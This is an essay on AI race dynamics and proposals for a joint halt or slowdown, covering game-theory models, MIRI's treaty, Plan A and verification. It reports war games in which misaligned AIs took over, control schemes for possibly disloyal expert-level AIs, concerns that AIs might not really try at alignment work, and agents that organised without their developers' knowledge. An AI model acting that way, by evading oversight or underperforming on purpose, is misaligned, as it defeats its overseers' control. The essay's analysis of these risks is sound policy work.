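This model only partly supports the common claim that restraint is futile. A leading team can slow down to take precautions and still win, as long as it doesn't use up its lead. A trailing team has less reason to skimp on safety if it dislikes its rival less. The model also can't show whether AGI is inevitable, because Armstrong and colleagues didn't give the teams the option of not building AI.

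They also left out the possibility that one team's safety research helps another. Grace built a spreadsheet that includes it. In one of her examples, your rival puts everything into capabilities. You have an even chance of finishing first if you do the same and no chance if you put everything into safety, but half of your safety work carries over to your rival. An unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Even with risks this low, you do best in the model by giving up the race and working entirely on safety, because getting your rival halfway to full safety is worth more than your chance of winning. Grace admits that her models probably aren't very good, but they do show that a developer can lose ground and still get more of what it wants.

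In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how much one AI company in the present situation could reduce the risk by slowing down alone. The model has three laboratories in the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%. If just one adopts the slower pace, the other two slow down only partway, so the risk falls much less.

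Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and calls the results illustrative. They are not forecasts, but the comparison is useful. In this model, a company that slows down alone does some good but lowers its own chance of winning. The claim that it "only loses ground" is therefore too strong, though it does seem to achieve much less than a common rule would.

### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game

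Whether rivals could stop together depends on what each would do if it knew that the other had stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building AGI whatever the other does, so both want to break any agreement to stop. In an assurance game, each side would stop if it were sure that the other had, so they build only if they distrust each other.

Grace shows that the same contest can be either, depending on how dangerous AGI is. In her example, building costs one unit. A side that builds alone takes everything the other has, which is ten units. If there is a disaster, both sides lose their ten units. These are the average results for one side ("you"):

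| | No chance of disaster | 50% chance of disaster | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

On these payoffs, if the chance of disaster is below 45%, each side does best to build whether or not its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Between 45% and 90%, each side does best to match its rival, which makes it an assurance game. Above 90%, neither side has any reason to build, even if its rival is building.

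Those percentages come from made-up payoffs, and human extinction is worse than losing ten times the cost of a research project. If each side would instead lose a hundred units in a disaster, then a disaster probability of about 8% is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. But the larger loss doesn't change what you should do against a rival who is certain to build. The disaster is then just as likely whether or not you join in, so you only have to compare first place with second.

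The gloomiest of these models also relies on this mechanism. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats AGI as a race in which each side fears that the other will deploy first. Each side therefore expects to face the shared catastrophe whether or not it races, so both race however large the catastrophe would be. This is a serious warning about rivals who take each other's racing for granted. It has less force if both could hold back, because the catastrophe doesn't happen if nobody deploys AGI, and the rivals then have to give the danger its full weight when they decide.

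Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same progression from racing to restraint with a quite different set-up. They model two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm can improve on by changing its own) is for both to race. At intermediate risk, they may either race or pace themselves, and at high risk the only equilibrium is to pace themselves. When they pace themselves, a firm that has fallen behind hurries to catch up while the leader stops and waits. These firms care only about profit, so restraint should be somewhat easier for firms whose managers also care about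 everyone else.

The thresholds vary from game to game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with two thresholds. If players must either always develop safely or always develop unsafely, the only equilibrium is the unsafe one when the risk is below 51.5%, and the safe one when it is above 92.1%. But a player who develops unsafely in this game risks only its own winnings, so we can infer little from those figures about a catastrophe that everyone shares.

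Small changes to the payoffs can also change the game. At one stage *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a country 4 points for racing alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma. It then cuts the 4 to 3, arguing that a lead may not be large enough to dominate anyone and that rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. Racing is then still the better choice if the rival races, but no better than holding back if the rival holds back. If the payoff for racing alone falls below 3, the countries are in an assurance game.

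*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes the boldest claim for cooperation, arguing that the belief driving the race, that superintelligence would bring decisive military superiority, is also what makes racing so dangerous. A rival who shared this belief might attack the data centres first, and losing control of an AI able to defeat every army would be disastrous. States therefore face an assurance game, which the paper calls a "trust dilemma", and they would gain so much from cooperating that an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

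The payoffs it uses, read in the way that fits its text, are 10 each for joint restraint, 1 each for racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too. That threshold is low because of the specific payoffs, not because the game is an assurance game. Grace's payoffs with a 50% chance of disaster also form an assurance game, but there a player should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will. So even if the choice over AGI is an assurance game, restraint may still require a lot of trust.

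### What Washington and Beijing have said

Bessent's remark that nothing else matters if China gets ahead describes a prisoner's dilemma, whether or not he meant it so literally. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the same view as a formula, in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. A country that pauses alone becomes less secure, so every country races and safety falls to the minimum. The formula gives this result because it has no term for a catastrophe that hits both countries. Adding a large enough term could turn the dilemma into an assurance game.

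Trump agrees with his Treasury Secretary. After Amodei and others called in September for a slowdown, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026). He also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI.

China didn't welcome the calls either. It described them as "fearmongering" out of a "Cold War playbook", and Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for its foreign ministry, said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. This doesn't prove that Bessent was right, because much of China's objection was to the warning in Amodei's essay that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) describes China as promoting cooperation on AI while refusing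 to treat AI governance as a contest that it must be prevented from winning. Neither China's reaction to the calls nor its general support for cooperation shows whether it would accept an offer to stop on equal terms.

In 2022, Grace noticed an odd implication of the American position. If only the fear that China would press ahead keeps the United States from restraining its companies, then China is well placed to reduce the danger, since it could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the Americans to agree. The same is true with the roles reversed. As long as neither government makes an offer, each can blame the other for the lack of a slowdown.

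American companies have come closer to acting together. In July, Altman said that pacing development as models become more capable was "in everyone's interest", Axios reports. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit the speed of development or set penalties. Gan concludes that it wouldn't slow the race, because each company would still gain as much as before from going faster.

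Grace is also less pessimistic than most about persuading people. In a survey she cites, the median machine learning researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity, even before ChatGPT changed many minds. She wrote to about a thousand researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred replied, giving much the same answers as Americans would have. This is weak evidence about what governments would do, and researchers can hold such beliefs for years while continuing to build AI. Still, a 5–10% chance of extinction is enough to matter. It is close to the 8% at which the modified version of Grace's game stops being a prisoner's dilemma, although a different guess about how bad a disaster would be would change that threshold.

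### Who exactly cannot stop

"AGI cannot be stopped" can mean that no company can stop it, that no country can, or that all of them together can't. The political philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith have developed an account of feasibility that helps separate these claims. In *Political Feasibility*, they start from the rough idea that something is feasible if we could actually bring it about. Silva sets out the details in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (2019).

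Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, make an outcome impossible. Soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions, culture and other people's motives, make it less likely, but people can overcome them. An agent's own unwillingness does not count as a constraint on that agent. Feasibility also changes over time. Somebody who knows no Portuguese can't speak it fluently today, but may be able to after a few years of study.

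Most importantly, an outcome has to be feasible for some agent. That agent can be a person or an organised group, such as a company or a state, but not an unorganised collection of people.

By this standard, a company can stop developing AGI. Its leaders may expect to lose their investors, their staff and eventually the company, which gives them reasons not to stop but doesn't make them unable to. Silva makes the same point about American politicians. A senator who defies donors and constituents to vote for a healthcare bill will probably lose the next election, but can still vote for it. However, a single company can't prevent AGI by stopping unless the others stop too.

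The United States can also stop, since its government could order American companies to. When Bessent says it "can't", he conflates its ability to stop with two other claims, that stopping would leave the country worse off and that it would not stop China. The first is about whether a pause is desirable, and it could be true. The second concerns a soft constraint, because the United States can influence China's motives, for better or worse, by what it offers and does. How feasible a worldwide halt is for Washington therefore depends on how likely it is to succeed if it tries, and nobody can estimate that from its refusal to try.

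A global halt to AGI is in one sense infeasible today, because countries do not act as a single agent and no body could decide on a halt and carry it out everywhere. But states can create such a body, or at least bind themselves to act together on this one matter. They would need an agreement and a way to check that everyone was keeping to it. The strongest defensible version of the third premise is that they won't manage this before somebody builds AGI. That is a forecast about diplomacy and the speed of research, and it could be right, but it falls well short of showing that AGI is inevitable.

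### From "somebody will build it" to "we should build it"

Even if the forecast is right and somebody will build AGI eventually, there is still a choice about when, as well as about who builds it and how. The argument leaves out this choice, which may be the most important one left. Gan's three laboratories build AGI whether they race or follow a common rule, but under the rule they take more than four years longer and most of the danger goes away.

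Each developer also has to decide whether to take part. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, because 20% is more than 10%. If it put China's chance at 5%, the same reasoning would lead it to stop. "Somebody will do it anyway" is a good reason to build AGI only for a developer whose building it would make the outcome better. Most developers believe theirs would, but at least some of them must be wrong.

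Another worry is that people make AGI inevitable by believing that it is. Fisher and Severini trace predictions of unstoppable progress back to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and later concluded that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) criticises a 2024 essay by Altman for making AGI look like the natural next step after thousands of years of discovery, when it is the result of recent investment decisions.

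Anyone convinced that AGI is coming has a strong reason to get there first. Fisher and Severini warn of this competitive pressure, and OpenAI's strategy is a fair example of it. Pachocki says the company aims at recursive self-improvement partly because it would otherwise fall behind. *Against racing to AGI* adds that when a country races, its rivals conclude that they must race too, and perhaps that mutual restraint was never possible.

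How much it matters whether rivals believe AGI can be stopped depends on which game they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma the belief makes no difference, since each side builds AGI whatever it expects of the other. In an assurance game beliefs decide the result, because two governments that would both prefer to stop will race if each is sure the other won't stop, and each can then say it was right. If AGI is as dangerous as many of its builders say, the rivals are probably closer to an assurance game, and their talk of inevitability does real harm.

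Optimism would not necessarily fix the problem. In Grace's game, the side that wrongly trusts its rival loses all ten units, which is worse than racing. John Strand, who owns an information security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works for one side only if it believes the other will slow down too, and a sensible government would want evidence before believing that.

Models of the race give different results on whether more information makes it safer. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams take the fewest risks when nobody knows how capable anyone is. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster falls from 42% under full knowledge to zero under complete ignorance. A team that can see it is only slightly behind knows it can win by sacrificing a little safety. But the teams in this model choose once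 and can't react to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react, and secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because the longer a firm can hide what it has built, the larger the lead it can gain by cheating before its rival responds.

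## How a joint halt or slowdown would work and be checked

A government that is willing to stop only if its rival does must be able to check whether the rival has stopped. Two groups have worked out in detail what such checks would require. One wants a treaty that halts progress towards superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe, which could take decades. The other wants the United States and China to let AI advance under joint supervision and reach superintelligence in about 2040. Both plans rely on the fact that frontier models need thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, come from a handful of factories and are hard to hide in large numbers.

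### A treaty against superintelligence

The treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would eventually include almost every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Countries that joined could keep using AI chips, and the coalition could sanction those that refused. The draft text gives the United States and China each a veto on an executive council, and a technical body under the council would run the inspections and adjust the limits.

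The limits on training would depend on how many operations a run uses. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be banned. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in person and check that it uses only techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10²² would need no approval. The limits are deliberately low because nobody knows at what size a training run becomes dangerous. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which Sanders and Casar's pause would begin, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times that limit. Existing models could stay in use, but any further training would be limited to 10²³ operations.

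To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen chips running efficiently need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a small unmonitored cluster could reach the lower limit but would struggle to reach the upper one. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and check that the owners were only running existing models or doing other permitted work. If they couldn't verify this, the chips would have to stay off.

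Like any compute cap, this one would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold gain every year. At that rate, one H100 three years from now could do more than sixteen can today. A breakthrough could have a similar effect without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of ordinary progress by itself.

The treaty would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips. It would still allow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could probably notice a large project. A few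 people with a new idea and ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

A country that suspects a secret project can ask for an inspection, and if the council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours. But China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory, leaving the other to rely on its own spies and satellites. If members found credible evidence of a violation, they could move from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, to military strikes on data centres, including those of countries that never joined. That threat could work on a small country, but it is much less credible between two nuclear powers, so the treaty would depend mainly on both governments continuing to believe that superintelligence would kill them too.

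Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would have drawbacks. The world would go without useful AI abilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, industry and financial markets would lose money, and governments would gain powers that they could abuse. The halt might also fail. Leaders could one day have to weigh the risk that someone is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

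### Plan A

In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters at the AI Futures Project published a more permissive design, called Plan A. *AI 2040* describes it in a year-by-year story in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. They recommend the plan but don't predict that it will happen. In the story the US government makes only good decisions, but China and other countries look after their own interests and cheat when it suits them.

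In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026), who wrote a small part of the scenario, says the deal begins with the two governments taking joint control of the supply of new chips. This is fairly easy because so few companies can design or make them. The governments then track down existing chips using customer records and the heavy electricity use of large data centres. The project estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. All of these chips go to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect. The deal is designed for governments that don't trust each other at all, so each plans as if the other had hidden every chip it could.

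In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes a plan in which development stops for about six months in 2029 and then resumes under new rules. Companies may not use automated research to set off an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid recursive self-improvement. They must publish their training methods, model designs and the activity of their research data centres almost as it happens, but conversations with customers stay private. Nobody can hoard a breakthrough, so companies in other countries catch up. Kokotajlo prefers this to ordinary audits because an auditor who visits once a month may miss things or believe a false explanation, while a rival company has a strong incentive to spot a dangerous experiment and complain about it.

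The two governments also cap how capable AI may become, and they raise the cap together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at the level of the best human experts. Kokotajlo thinks developers could probably control such systems, even if some were disloyal, by locking them inside secure data centres and having AIs from other companies watch them. Those measures wouldn't work on a superintelligence. Vast numbers of these expert-level AIs then spend years on alignment research, and the governments allow superintelligence only once that research has succeeded. If it hasn't succeeded by 2040, the pause continues.

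In the scenario, the economy keeps growing very fast because the ceiling limits how clever AIs can be but not how many there are. An AI that matches the best engineers is cheaper and faster than they are, and anyone with more chips can run more copies, so the number of these workers doubles once or twice a year. Economic growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, and countries agree to cap it at one doubling a year by trading limited rights to computing power. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a dividend from the AI economy supports everyone else. No economy like this has ever existed, so these figures could be wildly wrong. But Kokotajlo expects that even AI frozen at today's level would, over 20 years, change the world about as much as the internet did.

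The new chips built during the deal make its breakdown more dangerous. Kokotajlo reckons that a developer one year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away with the computing power of 2033. Plan A therefore lets each side destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal began. The chips could need a regular code from the rival country to keep working. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each side's troops could seize the other's data centres without attacking its homeland.

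Kokotajlo's team calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after nuclear deterrence, but the researcher Tom Davidson has pointed out that it would deter less. A country under nuclear attack can be expected to retaliate, but one that destroyed a cheating rival's data centres would lose its own in return, along with much of its economy, so it might let the breach go. Kokotajlo wants the attacker's losses to be high, because otherwise governments would threaten each other's data centres over tariffs. He accepts that a government with a fairly convincing case that its AI is safe might go ahead anyway, betting that no one would carry out the threat. But he worries most that regulators will approve a dangerous system by mistake.

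Kokotajlo worries less about secret projects. In one branch of the scenario, the Chinese Communist Party uses smuggled chips to build one beneath a hydroelectric power station. Kokotajlo's team assumes such a project would have the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s when the world has about 200 million, half of them working on AI research and development. The open projects would have about two hundred times as much computing power for research. He argues that if the secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, the open ones could do it in a few months, so anyone who fears secret projects should fear the present situation even more.

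That is a good reason to prefer a deal to no deal. It is less reassuring once the deal is in force, because only the open projects would be holding back, and the secret one could read everything they published. Kokotajlo's answer is to let the open projects advance just fast enough to stay ahead.

### How the two designs differ

| | MIRI's treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| How long does it last? | Until superintelligence looks safe, potentially decades | About a decade, or longer if alignment remains unsolved |
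| How capable may AI become? | Little beyond what existing models and small training runs allow | Up to the best human experts, then superintelligence after a long pause |
| What happens to research on algorithms? | A ban on work that advances general-purpose AI | A slower pace, with full publication |
| What happens to new chips? | Production under supervision, possibly with an annual limit | Rapid growth, which supplies most of the progress |
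| What happens if a party leaves? | A year's notice and the loss of its large clusters | Rivals can destroy its new data centres |

The designs differ most on algorithms. MIRI's treaty would try to stop people from discovering better ones. Plan A would only slow discovery, by steering companies towards larger training runs, and would make whatever they discover public. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement considered this a fatal flaw, because somebody would probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict such knowledge to researchers with security clearances, and to have Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

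One of the plan's authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to the idea if there was enough political will. Another commenter asked what would keep both governments in the deal once they knew of such an algorithm, since each could run it in secret. The reader agreed that this would be very bad and mainly hoped to delay the discovery.

MIRI's draft and Plan A also handle withdrawal differently. Under MIRI's draft, a departing country gives a year's notice, surrenders or disables its large clusters, and accepts that others may still attack it if it tries to build superintelligence. A country that planned a dash for superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Plan A doesn't need the departing country's cooperation if the kill switches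 work. But the switches would only return the country to the computing power it had before the deal, and it would keep everything it had learned about algorithms since.

### Shutting down or going slowly

Kokotajlo's team calls a global shutdown Plan S and treats it as a serious alternative. Kokotajlo's main objection is that it probably wouldn't last. Alexander points to the record of arms control. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades before the last one was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI deal is likely to collapse too, its members should get something useful done first. Alexander adds that a secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips might succeed in somewhat more than a decade, and that inspectors can't police a deal once a university's computers can train a dangerous model.

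Supporters of a shutdown think this is too pessimistic about cooperation. Kokotajlo grants that they may be right, and says he would lean much more towards a shutdown if he were convinced deals could hold for decades.

A deeper disagreement is over who should do the alignment research. Kokotajlo doubts that humans could solve the problem by themselves in a decade, and Scher and colleagues also want to prepare for a long wait. Kokotajlo would have expert-level AIs do most of the work. Scher and colleagues consider it irresponsible to gamble on this, because the first such AIs may not be good enough to solve the problem, more capable ones are more likely to be dangerous, and people would struggle to tell whether either kind was really trying. They allow that it might work with much more caution than the field shows today. Plan A is meant to provide that caution, so the two camps may disagree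 less than their proposals suggest.

Some people would limit computing power and little else. Davidson suggests banning new data centres but letting algorithms improve. If the deal collapsed, competitors would first have to build new data centres, so the race would restart more slowly than under Plan A. A commenter on the announcement who proposed a similar "Plan A*" thought it would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

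Kokotajlo calls Davidson's version very reasonable but still prefers his own. Nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and he suspects that a new kind of AI is more likely than a bigger version of the old kind to break the techniques that keep it in check. Safety may also take more computing power. If the only design humans can understand needs ten times as much, a world without new data centres might not have enough.

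Kokotajlo's team ran about ten war games in which the United States and China started out wanting a deal like Plan A. These went much better on average than games without that assumption, but in one of them a cruder version of the deal failed. The players kept cutting the computing power available for AI development without looking at how companies used it. Researchers had few AIs to study or to help them, so they made little progress on alignment. Then a new administration lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened roughly twice.

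People made up these outcomes as they played, so we can't use the games to estimate how likely such a failure is. The games are also weak evidence against Davidson's proposal, which would let companies keep working with the data centres they have. But they illustrate how a halt could use up years of political goodwill and leave everyone knowing little more than before.

### What inspectors could check today

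Inspectors would have to check what the declared chips are doing and make sure that there are no undeclared ones. They could start with existing methods. A data centre with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and intelligence agencies can probably find one a tenth as large. Whether they could find one with 1,000 chips is doubtful, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. New chips are easier to track because the most advanced ones are made with machines from one company, ASML, and mostly in the factories of another, TSMC. At a declared site, inspectors can count chips, install cameras, and measure power and heat. They can also confirm that a chip is switched off, which is the surest check but also the most expensive for the chip's owner.

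The tools that would let owners keep using their chips are less mature. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so slowing the connections between chips could limit a data centre to running models. Engineers still have to develop reliable kits for this, as well as ways to check a company's reports about its work without seeing its secrets. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment for Plan A to take one or two years, and Kokotajlo estimates it would cost less than $10 billion at first and later add 0.1–1% to the price of each data centre. Chips that can report their own use, and that a state can't secretly tamper with, may be two to five years away.

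Nobody yet has a good way to check what a permitted model is doing. When MIRI's team drafted its treaty in 2025, it could assume that existing models weren't capable enough to help much in building superintelligence, so it concentrated on preventing new training. It warned that if AI could automate a substantial part of AI research, governments would also have to control how people used models, with more invasive inspections. By Amodei's account, AI now does a growing part of that research. A treaty that only stopped large training runs would therefore achieve less today than in 2025. Plan A handles this better, because it requires research data centres to publish their activity. But inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody was doing research in the private data centres that serve customers.

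### Conditional promises and a hotline

In June 2026 Anthropic conditionally offered to take part in a joint slowdown. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the company as wanting "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Its Anthropic Institute said it would expect to slow or pause if others verifiably did. According to Fortune (2026), the others would have to include "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". OpenAI made a similar offer that month when it called for an international organisation, though somebody would still have to decide when a slowdown was needed.

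Neither offer impressed the sceptics. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, described Anthropic's proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control" and argued that the race can't slow down. The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that tracking private data centres and research around the world is far harder than monitoring something physical, such as a nuclear facility. He is right about research, but the largest data centres are also physical facilities, and some use an entire power plant's electricity.

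Enderle also saw the announcement as more of a marketing strategy than a plan. A promise to stop once others verifiably stop doesn't constrain a company as long as nobody can verify that the others have stopped. The promise could still matter if the companies are in an assurance game, where each would rather stop if it were confident the others would too. A better test of their sincerity is whether they fund the missing verification tools. Kokotajlo thinks they should be setting up whole divisions to build these tools.

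The US–China incident hotline of September 2026 is a modest first step between the two governments. MIRI's team had listed hotlines among the steps governments could take immediately. Officials can use a hotline to ask whether an accident was an attack, but it doesn't help them count chips or look inside a data centre.

Kokotajlo now wishes that Plan A had begun with the United States regulating its own companies and then inviting China to match it. He suggests requiring frontier companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training. Research and training may take up half of that computing power today. He guesses, off the top of his head, that this would slow progress by 25–50%. He argues that it would slow China too, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones.

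### Surveillance, and a pause that never ends

On a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Under his proposal, companies could keep selling access to their models and training narrow ones, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that another panelist, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing the pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

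How much surveillance a ban needs depends on how small a forbidden project can be. The largest training runs take place in huge data centres, which governments could inspect without looking at anyone's laptop. Hodak's phrase therefore greatly exaggerates the surveillance needed in the first few years. But Hendrycks set no end date for the ban, and each year better algorithms make dangerous training possible on smaller machines.

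Scher and colleagues agree that monitoring consumer computers would be wrong, and they doubt it is possible, which is one reason they want to restrict research. Their treaty would spare ordinary computer users, but governments would have to monitor thousands of researchers instead. Alexander shares some of Hodak's concern. He thinks stopping technical progress entirely could require measures that look authoritarian, and he would rather finish the job before they become necessary.

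Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is a greater threat to freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its orders, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They add that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers and international oversight would make abuse less likely. This is a strong argument against an unrestrained race, but it doesn't show that their treaty is better than a milder deal such as Plan A, which would also prevent a sudden concentration of power while restricting researchers less.

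The other common fear is that a temporary stop would become permanent. This can happen without anyone planning it, as with the decades-long American ban on strep A vaccine trials. MIRI's conditions for lifting the halt include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Leaders might add others, such as a solution to mass unemployment. Someone could always argue that one of these conditions hadn't been met. The United States and China would also both have to agree to loosen the limits, so whichever was behind could keep the halt going to protect itself.

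Scher and colleagues answer that nobody knows how difficult alignment is, so it is safer to prepare for a long halt that leaders can shorten. Their draft schedules a review every three years. Kokotajlo and Alexander have the opposite worry, that the deal would collapse too early, and the history of arms control mostly supports them. But a treaty can be both too rigid and too fragile. A government that thought the halt was no longer needed, and couldn't persuade the other government, would have to either leave the treaty and give up its chips, or cheat.

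Plan A has the same weakness, since both governments must agree to raise the ceiling. Alexander would even wait until 2100 for superintelligence if trustworthy AIs said that making it safe would take that long. People would have expert-level AI in the meantime, though, so they would lose much less if the pause never ended.

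## What extra time would buy and what delay would cost

A pause lowers the risk only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer. Meanwhile, people go on dying of diseases that a well-behaved superintelligence might cure. Dwarkesh Patel asked "Pause to do what?" after *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) quoted his description of the Hugging Face agents. Patel thinks pausing right now would make an AI takeover more likely.

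Tech Times UK reports that Patel would support a pause to make sure that the AIs "about to kick off the intelligence explosion" are well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors. He objects to stopping without such a purpose. A worldwide halt would be hard to sustain, and computing infrastructure would keep accumulating while it lasted. If the halt collapsed, developers might have far more computing power to build the systems that matter but know little more about them than before.

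An early pause could also use up political support. The headline quotation of *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, is "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." People who see no danger during the pause may decide that it was pointless and refuse a second one when it would do more good.

Paul Christiano once led alignment at OpenAI and recently joined its board. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he wants the AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence halfway through the intelligence explosion, and it would then be too risky for the American companies to slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.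 Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano said that if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can.

Improving security is a better purpose for an early pause than most, because engineers can protect files without a more powerful model to study, and a company can test its progress by hiring people to break in. But good security doesn't make AI systems aligned, and Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

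### How close to the danger researchers need to get

Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for a pause to have been worthwhile, but he calls the current ones an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He therefore highly values an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants people to use the technology.

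But if better models make for better safety research, next year's models should be more informative still. Someone could use Amodei's argument to put off slowing down every year until it was too late. Grace had already come across a version of this argument in 2022, in which the best strategy is to get as close to dangerous AI as possible and then stop. That strategy requires developers to know where the danger begins and be able to stop just short of it.

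In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, argues that at every stage of AI development, people need enough time to make sure that the AIs they build next won't destroy humanity. If they run out of time at any one stage, they fail. Automated alignment research can shorten the time they need, but they still have to do the work before they build the next system, because they can't wait for the first model capable of taking over the world to find out whether it would try.

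Some people would therefore pause when AI reaches human level. According to Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, they think AI won't be catastrophically dangerous before then and that human-level AI will help with safety research. Dickens wants to pause as soon as possible and thinks the later pause would be harder to achieve. That seems likely, because AI will be earning more money by then, and if it is also doing AI research, a government that acts three months late could miss its chance.

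Whether it makes sense to wait for that help depends on which abilities arrive first. In a discussion of *We can pause early (before AIs pose significant risk) at little cost*, one participant argues that AIs are getting better at software and mathematics faster than they are becoming misaligned or good at secret sabotage, so they should speed up safety research before they become a serious threat. Another replies that we can learn little from today's harmless models about a model good enough to double the speed of alignment research. The Hugging Face attack supports the second view, because agents that were extremely useful for research were also willing and able to organise without their developers' knowledge.

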